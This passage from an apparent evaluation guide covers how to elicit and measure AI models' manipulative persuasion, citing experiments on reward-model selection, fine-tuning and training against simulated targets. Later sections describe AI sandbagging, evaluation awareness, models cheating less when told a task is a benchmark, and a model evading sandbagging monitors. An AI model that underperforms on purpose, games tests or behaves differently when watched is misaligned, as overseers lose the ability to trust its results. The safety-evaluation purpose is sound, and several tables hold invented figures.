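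They also tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They selected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment and trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to reply as the AI had in those conversations. Participants then talked with versions of each Llama model that used neither method, one of them, or both. All the versions had some fine-tuning for conversation, so learning to chat could not by itself explain a gain.

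Selection by the reward model increased the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by 2.32 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and combining the two methods brought no clear extra benefit. Selection raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 8.62 points in the third experiment.

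Fine-tuning the small model to persuade did little. Most of the gain came from a separate, much larger model that chose its replies, and anyone who wanted to repeat the result would need something similar. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", which leaves out the larger model's role.

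Supervised fine-tuning may have failed because some of its examples changed participants' opinions a lot when the participants were simply easy to convince. A model that imitates only successful conversations learns from these as well as from the ones in which the AI argued well. The reward model's training data also included conversations that achieved little, which may have helped it distinguish good replies from receptive participants. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the null result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning would fail with better examples.

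Selection helped closed models much less, with an average gain of 0.63 points. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and helped slightly in the third (0.80). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also note that all the candidates at each turn followed the same strategy instruction, so selecting among replies with different strategies could work better. They therefore regard their result as a likely lower bound on what a reward model can add.

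### Prompting, model size and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments let us compare elicitation with building a larger model. The accuracy figures in the table come from an AI fact-checker with web access, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
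| Supervised fine-tuning of the Llama models | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Selection by the reward model, Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the two most persuasive models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.59, estimated | Higher among models with the same later training |

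If the estimate for model size is right, the instruction to use facts and evidence had as much effect as a 28-fold increase in training computation (10 to the power of 2.29/1.59). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that elicitation in general can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase. An evaluator who prompts a large model carelessly may therefore get a lower score than a misuser who prompts a smaller model well.

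The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The two versions were probably about the same size, so the difference most likely came from post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a product. So a developer can change a model's persuasiveness considerably without building a larger one, and an evaluation of one version may not hold for the next.

Combining the methods also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues used the data to predict which combinations of model, instruction, training and personal information would be most persuasive. Conversations with those combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. They also contained about four times as many factual claims as the average (22.1 versus 5.6), and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with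 16.0%.

The evidence suggests that inaccuracy was more a by-product of the models making many claims than the reason they persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Across the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

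Extra facts seem to explain only a small part of the reward model's effect on persuasion. Using the reward model to choose replies added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models. When the researchers compared instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so 1.15 claims would explain only around 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. This rough calculation suggests that the reward model was also selecting for something else that persuades people. An evaluator should find out what it was, because a preference for guilt or false urgency would be much more worrying than a preference for clear explanations.

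### Training against simulated targets

Few evaluators can collect 56,283 conversations with people. Training against a simulated target is much cheaper, because the target's reactions supply the feedback.

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to persuade a listener, also a language model, that a false statement was true. For example, a persuader might claim that a writer who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. The researchers had models write messages using 11 psychological strategies, then paired messages that convinced the listener with messages that failed. Training made the models more likely to write the successful message in each pair. Training used 3,000 facts, and testing used another 1,919. The table shows how often each model succeeded with itself as the listener.

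| Model | Before training, no strategy | Before training, best strategy | After training, no strategy | After training, best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 41.6% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.4% | 55.3% | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 76.1% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

In Ju and colleagues' study, training improved Llama and Falcon under nearly all the strategies. The paper concludes this about the models in general, but Qwen got worse in 8 of 12 comparisons. When the models received no strategy, training added less than two points to Llama's and Falcon's success rates, which could be chance in a test of this size. Naming the best strategy added 8 to 13 points without training. The best strategy differed between models, so an evaluator should try several on each one.

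Success in this test may not reflect a change of belief either. Before training, Ju and colleagues reworded the question they asked the listener about the false fact, and success rates fell for every model. A listener that really believed the writer had worked in Paris would give the same answer however the question was worded, so the listener may often have been repeating the message it had just read.

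Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, to train Llama 3.2 3B on about 2,700 persuasion tasks. The model tried many messages on a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the reward was the change in the target's stated position. Training raised the average gain over three rounds of persuasion from 0.21 to 0.38 on a seven-step scale, still far below DeepSeek-R1's 1.27 against the same target.

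Training a model against a simulated target can teach it to exploit flaws in the simulation. Suppose the simulated target tends to agree when a message thanks it for being open-minded. Training would reinforce the thanks and raise the model's score, even if real people found the habit irritating and the model became no better at persuading them.

Cheng and You checked for this problem by testing the trained model on two targets not used in training. With the better of their two training methods for each target, the three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 on Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 on Qwen2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of one target. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports that training against a more psychologically realistic simulator carried over to unseen targets. But these targets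 were also language models, and they may share weaknesses that people don't have, such as a trained tendency to agree.

Better simulators can reduce the problem. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) warns of bias, sensitivity to wording and gradual drift in the behaviour of simulated users. *UserLM-R1* (2026) provides 220 cases that can help identify weak simulators. In these cases, an agent uses tactics such as false urgency to make a simulated user give up its goals. An evaluator could discard simulators that fail too often before using any for training.

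To find out whether training made the model better at manipulating people, the evaluator has to test it on people. Participants should talk with the versions from before and after training, under the same instructions. If the trained version does better with simulated targets but not with participants, it has probably learned to exploit the simulators. Training on human reactions could still improve its ability, because the model may have learned the wrong lessons from the simulators' feedback.

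### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or create one?

Suppose a model changes almost nobody's choice before fine-tuning but many people's choices afterwards. The model may already have been able to manipulate people, and fine-tuning only brought this out. A developer might object that the evaluator has created a more manipulative model and is blaming the original for what the new one does. Both interpretations are plausible, because much of what a model learns in its initial training doesn't appear until someone finds the right way to ask for it, but fine-tuning can also teach new skills.

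The scores alone can't settle the dispute. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that performance can improve with more data in either case. They propose measuring how much predictive information the model absorbs from the training examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. The excess description length is

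sum over the training examples of (cost before the model learns from the example − average cost on new examples after training)

Suppose two models learn to predict which of two messages persuaded more people. Both start by giving the right message a 50% probability and end at 90%. The first reaches 90% after five examples, so its total is 5 × 0.85 ≈ 4 bits. The second stays at 50% for 80 examples before it improves, so its total is 80 × 0.85 = 68 bits. The first model probably had most of the necessary ability already, while the second had to learn it from the data.

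Fast learning during fine-tuning suggests that a model already had the ability, but doesn't prove it. A single example can sometimes remove much of the uncertainty about a rule, and models also improve quickly at first when they are only learning the expected format. Donoway and colleagues develop their measure for tasks with correct answers, using theory and simple models, whereas a persuasive conversation has no single correct reply.

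Whether a method reveals a model's existing ability or adds to it can depend on what the evaluator counts as the model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' selection method, a reward model picked the best of the small Llama model's replies. Selection didn't change the Llama model, and participants saw only replies it had written, so in that sense the method revealed an ability. But the skill of recognising the best reply came from the reward model, which had learned it from people's reactions. The score therefore measures the two models together.

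Extra training runs can help show where an ability came from. The evaluator could fine-tune one copy of the model on manipulative conversations and another on the same number of ordinary ones. If both improve equally, the training probably removed refusals or made the model a better conversationalist. The evaluator could also train a much weaker model on the manipulative conversations. If it then manipulates people as well as the stronger one, most of the ability probably came from the data.

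For a release decision, how easily someone can obtain the ability matters more than whether training revealed or created it. Donoway and colleagues link the two, noting that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability with little data and computing, while an ability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. That barrier still offers little protection if a likely misuser already has the data.

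### Reporting what it took

Along with a score after elicitation, the evaluator should report how many examples the training used, whether those examples came from people, how much computing the training needed, what skills the team had and what access it had to the model. The UK AI Security Institute similarly distinguishes malicious actors by their technical ability, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources.

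Such an account would make the threat from the small Llama model look quite specific. Llama 3.1 8B is freely available and fairly cheap to run, but writing 12 candidates takes about 12 times as much computing per turn as writing one. To train the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tens of thousands of conversations in which they had measured people's opinions. A lone fraudster would struggle to collect that data. A large sales or fraud operation might already have records of who paid, which would be more useful.

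The next table gives invented results for two models in the subscription test. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the model's switching rate exceeded an honest persuader's. Each row also uses the methods in the rows above it.

| Elicitation | Who could plausibly do it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with a clear goal | Anyone with an account | 2 | 2 |
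| Refusals removed, several strategies tried | A skilled individual, if the weights are public | 9 | 3 |
| Selection among 12 replies | A small technical team | 11 | 5 |
| Training on 50,000 conversations with recorded outcomes | An organisation with its own data | 13 | 13 |

A skilled individual could get most of A's final effect without any persuasion data, while B remains fairly weak until someone trains it on a large collection of conversations. An evaluator who tested only the released models, or only the fully trained ones, would miss this difference and rate A and B as equally dangerous. If both models had public weights, A would be the more urgent concern. If A were available only through a company's chat service, users couldn't easily remove its refusals, and its score as released would better describe the risk from ordinary users, as long as the safeguards held and nobody stole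 the weights.

Misusers may also try harder than the evaluator did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that evaluations need to be conservative because others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. If the score was still rising at the last step, the evaluator should report that it had not levelled off. A new technique can also raise the score after release, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

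### The danger of building a better manipulator

Training a model to manipulate people for a test leaves the evaluator with trained weights, a collection of manipulative conversations that worked and perhaps a reward model, all of which others could misuse. The reward model may be the easiest to reuse, because it can choose among replies from other models, as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did for the Llama models.

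Training a model to persuade may also make it more deceptive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. An evaluator who trains a model to persuade should therefore test it again for deception before any participant interacts with it.

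Training a model to be more manipulative is often unnecessary. If a helpful-only model with a good prompt already changes enough people's choices to require strong safeguards, a more manipulative version would add danger without changing the decision about safeguards. Training is easier to justify when prompting and helpful-only models give a low score and the developer wants to rely on that score, for example before publishing a model's weights. Training is also one way to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

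If the evaluator does train a model, training it on a fictional, low-stakes subject such as the subscription plans limits what it learns about real fraud. Only a few people should have access to the model, and the evaluator should decide before training when to delete the weights and the reward model. For models that reach its exploratory level for harmful manipulation, Google's framework recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced outside groups. It suggests measures such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and continuous monitoring for intrusions. A small model trained for a test may fall far below that level, but anyone who steals it gets a model that doesn't refuse requests.

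Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and replication materials, and Ju and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can check the results. For a model trained on tactics such as guilt and false urgency, the evaluator can compromise by publishing only some of the material. This can include the effect sizes, the number of training examples, the computing used and the results of each elicitation step. Independent reviewers can examine the weights, the reward model and the successful conversations under controlled access.

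## Checking whether the model is holding back

A model in the subscription test might identify false urgency in nearly every dialogue, explain why the tactic works, and then fail to use it on anyone. This could be because the model is unable to manipulate people, is refusing or hedging, or is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The elicitation could also be weak.

The evaluator needs to know the cause of a low score because it affects how safe people are after release. If the model lacks the ability, most users won't be able to manipulate anyone with it. If it refuses, people are safe only as long as the safeguards hold. If the elicitation was weak, a user with a better prompt may succeed on the first day. Sandbagging would be the most worrying cause, because a model that deliberately underperforms on this test may do the same on tests of other dangerous abilities, so the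 developer couldn't rely on any of its low scores.

A model can also underperform unintentionally, and its low score would look the same as if it were holding back on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a developer who trains a model to stop refusing may instead get one that complies badly.

### Why poor persuasion is hard to diagnose

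When a model fails a maths problem, an evaluator can look for the step where it went wrong and ask whether such a capable model would make that mistake. Persuasion has no correct answer to check against, so deliberate failure is harder to spot. Suppose the model mentions a deadline in its first message, before the person has shown any interest. It may have misjudged the moment or deliberately chosen a bad one so that the attempt would fail, and the transcript would look the same either way.

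OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that, for sandbagging in general, a model's actions alone seldom show whether it performed poorly on purpose. Evaluators therefore also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A written plan to fail would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model tried. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so in ways that escaped monitors designed to catch sandbagging. That result doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being asked to.

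Differences between people make it even harder to tell whether a model is holding back. The changes in belief that Shen and colleagues measured varied so much from person to person that a few dozen failed conversations might only mean that those people were hard to persuade. Comparing the results with other persuasion tests doesn't help much. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers report several of these tests side by side as "persuasion" although they measure different things, and the tests' rankings of the same models hardly agree. Doing well on one test and badly on another is therefore not a sign that a model is holding back.

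### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Fine-tuning may let an evaluator stop a model from underperforming without knowing why it does so. A sharp improvement after training on a few examples would also suggest, though not prove, that the model already had most of the ability. To test how well fine-tuning works on a model they know is underperforming, researchers train a capable model to perform like a weaker one unless its instructions contain a password.

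Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, locked abilities behind a password in open models of about 7 billion parameters, then tried to recover them without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Examples from one area of maths also restored performance in the others.

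Poor examples worked much less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password. More examples of the same quality did not close the gap. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise good answers but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse in maths, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

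In those experiments, the researchers knew there was a hidden ability to find. Evaluators usually don't know that, so Taylor and colleagues set up an auditing game. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one task. It also gave some models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which looked suspicious but did not lower their scores. A second team, which didn't know which models were sandbagging, spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

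To win, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging. The table shows their overall confidence.

| Model | What it did | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on a hacking task | 93% | 49% |
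| Baobab | Performed normally, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Performed normally, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Performed normally | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the investigators were right only about Oak, and they wrongly named Cedar as the one model they would be confident to deploy. Trying different prompts misled them because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the harmless models' scores at least as much as the sandbagging models' scores. The percentages may be exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confident verdicts.

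An evaluator's expectations can produce a false alarm, as happened with Yew, a copy of a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The investigators expected more of a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary failures for signs of concealment. An evaluator who expects a famous new model to be a brilliant manipulator could easily make the same mistake.

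Training gave the investigators much better evidence. For each task they checked this way, they trained the model on one transcript of a stronger model solving it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the investigators correctly identified it as holding back. They ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking task. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password had raised it by only 13, so the gain after training doesn't show how much ability a model was hiding. Baobab was hiding nothing, but it also gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the investigators suspicious of it.

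Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance through training may be more practical than detecting it. But the training has to be close to the test. Examples from other tasks did not help with Oak, and training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered nothing. They cite earlier successes with anti-refusal training, including Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which also used password-locked models, but note that the earlier studies often trained on material much closer to the test.

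### When the good examples have to come from people

Neither the password experiments nor the auditing game tested persuasion, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks. The task most like persuasion was explaining faults in code, where many wordings are acceptable. Training on good examples fell well short of restoring the hidden performance on this task, while reinforcement learning restored most of it. Greenblatt and colleagues think this happened because the hidden ability had itself come from reinforcement learning, so the result may be weak evidence about open-ended tasks in general.

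Finding good examples is much harder for persuasion. A program is a good example if it works. A conversation is a good example only if it changed what the person did, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done otherwise. In the invented results with four groups, 45% of people chose the promoted plan when the model used false urgency, 37% chose it after talking with an honest persuader, and 25% after a neutral conversation. Suppose the evaluator picks one successful conversation from the false-urgency group. If no one who would have chosen the plan anyway was put off by the tactic, the chance that this person would have chosen it after a neutral conversation is

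0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 56%

The chance that an honest persuader would have been enough is 0.37 / 0.45 ≈ 82%. Fewer than one in five of these "good" conversations would show someone being persuaded because of manipulation, so a single one would be an unreliable training example.

An evaluator could take the approach from a promising transcript, test it on several hundred new participants, and keep it only if it beats the honest persuader. This would be more reliable than relying on the transcript alone. Even then, a failure to improve would not rule out that the model is holding back. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on thousands of persuasive conversations with people and gained almost nothing.

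It is also unclear who should provide the examples. The investigators in the auditing game used transcripts from a stronger model, but there may be no model stronger than the newest one. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. If a model could out-persuade any salesperson, training it on salespeople's conversations might raise it only a little above their level, as happened with the examples from Llama 7B.

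Detecting a recovery also takes more data in a persuasion test. Taylor and colleagues could give a model the same 100 questions with and without the password and compare the results question by question. If the model solved 12 questions only with the password and 2 only without it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But hearing a sales pitch once can change how a person responds to it the second time, so a persuasion test has to compare separate groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45% in the share of people who switch, an evaluator would need about 370 people in each group.

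Internal signs of deception would be hard to use as well. In the auditing game, a detector for such signs correctly pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also set it off in other models. In a manipulation test, a model that conceals its goal and invents a deadline is being deceptive, but it is also doing what the evaluator asked. The detector might therefore react more strongly to a model that is trying to manipulate than to one that is holding back.

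### Can the model recognise the test?

A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise them, and this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become common. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI reports that at high reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

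The rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on how realistic the test is. When OpenAI used simulated tools to rerun 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra showed evaluation awareness in only 9.6% of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did.

A model noticing that it is being tested matters only if this changes what it does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states and had a judge score how far awareness shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness to a concrete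 choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs that information to correct a score.

The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

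A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, cited by OpenAI, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly matching cases of real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Every model respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

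A model could similarly mistake the purpose of a persuasion test. It may stay bland if it treats the test as a check on its honesty, or try harder than it would with a real customer if it treats the test as a game. No study found so far has measured evaluation awareness in persuasion tests, but some of them look easy to recognise. Descriptions of MakeMeSay and MakeMePay may well be in a model's training data, since researchers have used both for years and Cheng and colleagues ran them again with newer models as the targets. MakeMePay also gives the model the role of a con artist. In the subscription test, the likely clues are the invented company and an instruction that names the tactic.

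Human participants make a test more realistic, but a model can still recognise it as a test from an odd instruction or a long series of similar scenarios. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a set of social scenarios within one continuous conversation. A character designed to be sceptical remarked that it was going through a "lightning round" and later suspected that the scenarios were checking whether its advice stayed consistent. Each scenario ran only once per character, so this example doesn't show how often such suspicion occurs.

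Evaluators can check how realistic a test is before relying on it. OpenAI had a judge model pick the real transcript from pairs of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. An evaluator could do the same with test conversations and real customer-service chats. The evaluator could also record the model's apparent guess about what the test measures and, like Hsu and Arnesen, compare its success under each guess.

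### Working through a diagnosis

Suppose the model that couldn't use false urgency on anybody had identified it in 92% of dialogues. An evaluator runs several more comparisons to find out why it couldn't use the tactic. The figures in the table are invented. Each is the rise in switching, in percentage points, compared with a neutral conversation. None of the studies described here has tried this procedure on persuasion, so what follows is inferred from their results.

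| Version and goal | Effect |
|---|---|
| Released model, harmful goal | 2 |
| Released model, harmless goal | 14 |
| Helpful-only model, harmful goal | 4 |
| Helpful-only model, harmful goal, after training on 20 good conversations | 15 |
| Older and weaker model, harmful goal | 9 |

The harmless goal is to promote a plan that suits the participant, and the harmful one is to promote a plan that costs a few cents more and provides less. Participants in both tests come from the same pool. The model's 14-point gain with the harmless goal shows that it can persuade. But a worse plan is harder to sell, so the drop to 2 points with the harmful goal doesn't prove that the model held back. If both effects had been small, inability or weak elicitation would have been a more likely explanation, although a model that recognised both tests could have held back in both.

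*Propensities Please* (2026) gave models ordinary data-analysis questions with a note claiming that good answers would show an ability to falsify research, to see whether a model's score would fall when it believed the note. An evaluator could make this comparison fairer in a similar way, by having the model promote the suitable plan to everyone and telling it in half of the conversations that success would count as evidence of dangerous manipulation. If the effect fell from 14 points to 5 in those conversations, a harder task could not be the reason.

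Even that fall might have an innocent explanation, because the note could simply make the model cautious. It may be hard to tell whether a model suspects a test or suspects misuse. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness made that model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests. But it also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with a real fraudster.

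Comparing the released and helpful-only versions tests whether refusals explain the small effect. Here, removing the refusals raised the effect only from 2 to 4 points. If the effect had risen to 14, the safeguards would have been the obvious reason for the low result. The small gain makes open refusal an unlikely explanation, but a helpful-only model may still hedge or sandbag. Anti-refusal training had no effect on the sandbagging models in the auditing game.

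Training on 20 good conversations raised the effect from 4 points to 15, which suggests the model already had much of the ability. A second copy trained on 20 ordinary conversations would show whether the content of the examples mattered. Weak elicitation could also explain the jump, since a single worked example helped o1-preview in MindGames. If training had brought no improvement, the model could still have been holding back, because the examples might have been poor.

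It is also odd that an older, weaker model achieved 9 points with the harmful goal and the new one only 2. Larger models were generally more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a reversal deserves a closer look. But the newer model may have had stricter safety training, and reversals also occur when no model is holding back. In the auditing game, a small Llama model won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games, which was surprisingly good compared with much larger models that were not hiding any ability.

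All of these results fit a model that sandbags when the goal is harmful. They are equally consistent with a model that has a habit of hedging, which removing refusals didn't eliminate but a few examples of confident selling did. Since one habit could explain every result, the evaluator shouldn't count the results as independent evidence.

The answer also depends on how common sandbagging is. If 10 models in 200 sandbag, and training produces a large jump in 90% of those and 20% of the rest, then 9 sandbagging models and 38 others will show a large jump. A model that shows one therefore has only a 19% chance (9 out of 47) of being a sandbagger. Nobody knows the real rates for persuasion, and Taylor and colleagues say that even for their own tasks, ten models and one team of investigators were too few to estimate how reliable detection is.

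To judge whether this model can manipulate people, the evaluator should use the 15 points it achieved after training, whether or not it had been holding back. Whether it had been holding back matters more for the developer's other tests. If sandbagging remains plausible, the developer should repeat those tests after training the model on good examples of each task, because the auditing game suggests that removing underperformance on one task may not remove it on another.

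## Recruiting human participants: numbers, cost and protection

Every figure in that diagnosis would have to come from a separate group of people, and the neutral conversations need participants too. The evaluator has to decide how many people the test requires before recruiting anyone, because a test with too few participants may miss a real effect, while one with too many wastes money and exposes more people to manipulation than necessary.

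### How many people a test needs

Suppose participants rate an opinion from 0 to 100 after talking with a model, and the evaluator compares their average with that of a control group. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary, and δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test, so a model with no effect will appear to have an effect in 5% of tests. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of δ.

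If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392 people per group. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points takes 1,568 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number. A standard deviation of 25 is realistic, since Shen and colleagues measured changes in belief with a standard deviation of about 22.

Researchers can use earlier studies to estimate what difference to expect. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. With the same standard deviation, a study needs 613 people per group to detect a difference of 4 points and 98 per group to detect 10.

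Influence that people don't notice may be much weaker than open persuasion, so detecting it may take far more participants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Detecting an effect of 0.36 takes about 121 people per group, but detecting one of 0.034 would take about 13,600. The experiment could show that covert persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion, but it could not measure the covert effect precisely.

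An evaluator can save money by asking for people's opinions before the conversation and adjusting for them in the analysis. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of *r*, this multiplies the required number of people by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 reduces it from 392 per group to 200. Testing several outcomes requires more people, because each outcome adds another chance of a false alarm and the test for each must be stricter to compensate. An evaluator who tests four outcomes and divides the 5% significance level equally among them needs about 558 people per group instead of 392.

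The subscription test records a choice rather than a rating, so the calculation uses the shares of people who choose the promoted plan in the two groups, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The next table applies this to the invented results for the four groups: 25% (neutral conversation), 37% (honest persuader), 40% (hidden goal) and 45% (hidden goal and false urgency).

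| Comparison | Difference (points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency and neutral conversation | 20 | 86 |
| False urgency and honest persuader | 8 | 589 |
| False urgency and hidden goal alone | 5 | 1,529 |
| Hidden goal alone and honest persuader | 3 | 4,122 |

An evaluator can use fewer than 100 people per group to show that the model influenced participants, but needs about seven times as many to show that manipulation worked better than honest persuasion. A study sized for the first comparison will usually be far too small for the second, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that manipulation is no more effective than honest persuasion.

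### What the test costs

A reasonable illustrative payment is $8 per person, which covers 20 minutes at $15 an hour (the rate Moore and colleagues paid) and a $3 bonus that the participant can keep or give away. The table assumes three groups and a standard deviation of 25 points. The last column multiplies the cost by nine to cover a study of each of three domains in each of three countries.

| Difference to detect (points) | People per group | People in three groups | Cost of one study | Cost of nine studies |
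|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 294 | $2,352 | $21,168 |
| 5 | 392 | 1,176 | $9,408 | $84,672 |
| 2.5 | 1,568 | 4,704 | $37,632 | $338,688 |

These figures leave out the recruitment platform's fees and the salaries of the people who write the scenarios and check the transcripts. Longer sessions also cost more. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants received $12 each for sorting emails for about 65 minutes.

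Nine studies that can each detect a 5-point difference need 10,584 people, close to the 10,101 that Akbulut and colleagues recruited. Each of their studies had about 374 people per group, except in India, where the figure was about 307. But their outcomes were all yes-or-no, such as whether a belief flipped. With 374 people per group and shares near 40%, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more, so it made sense to combine the three countries before comparing the groups.

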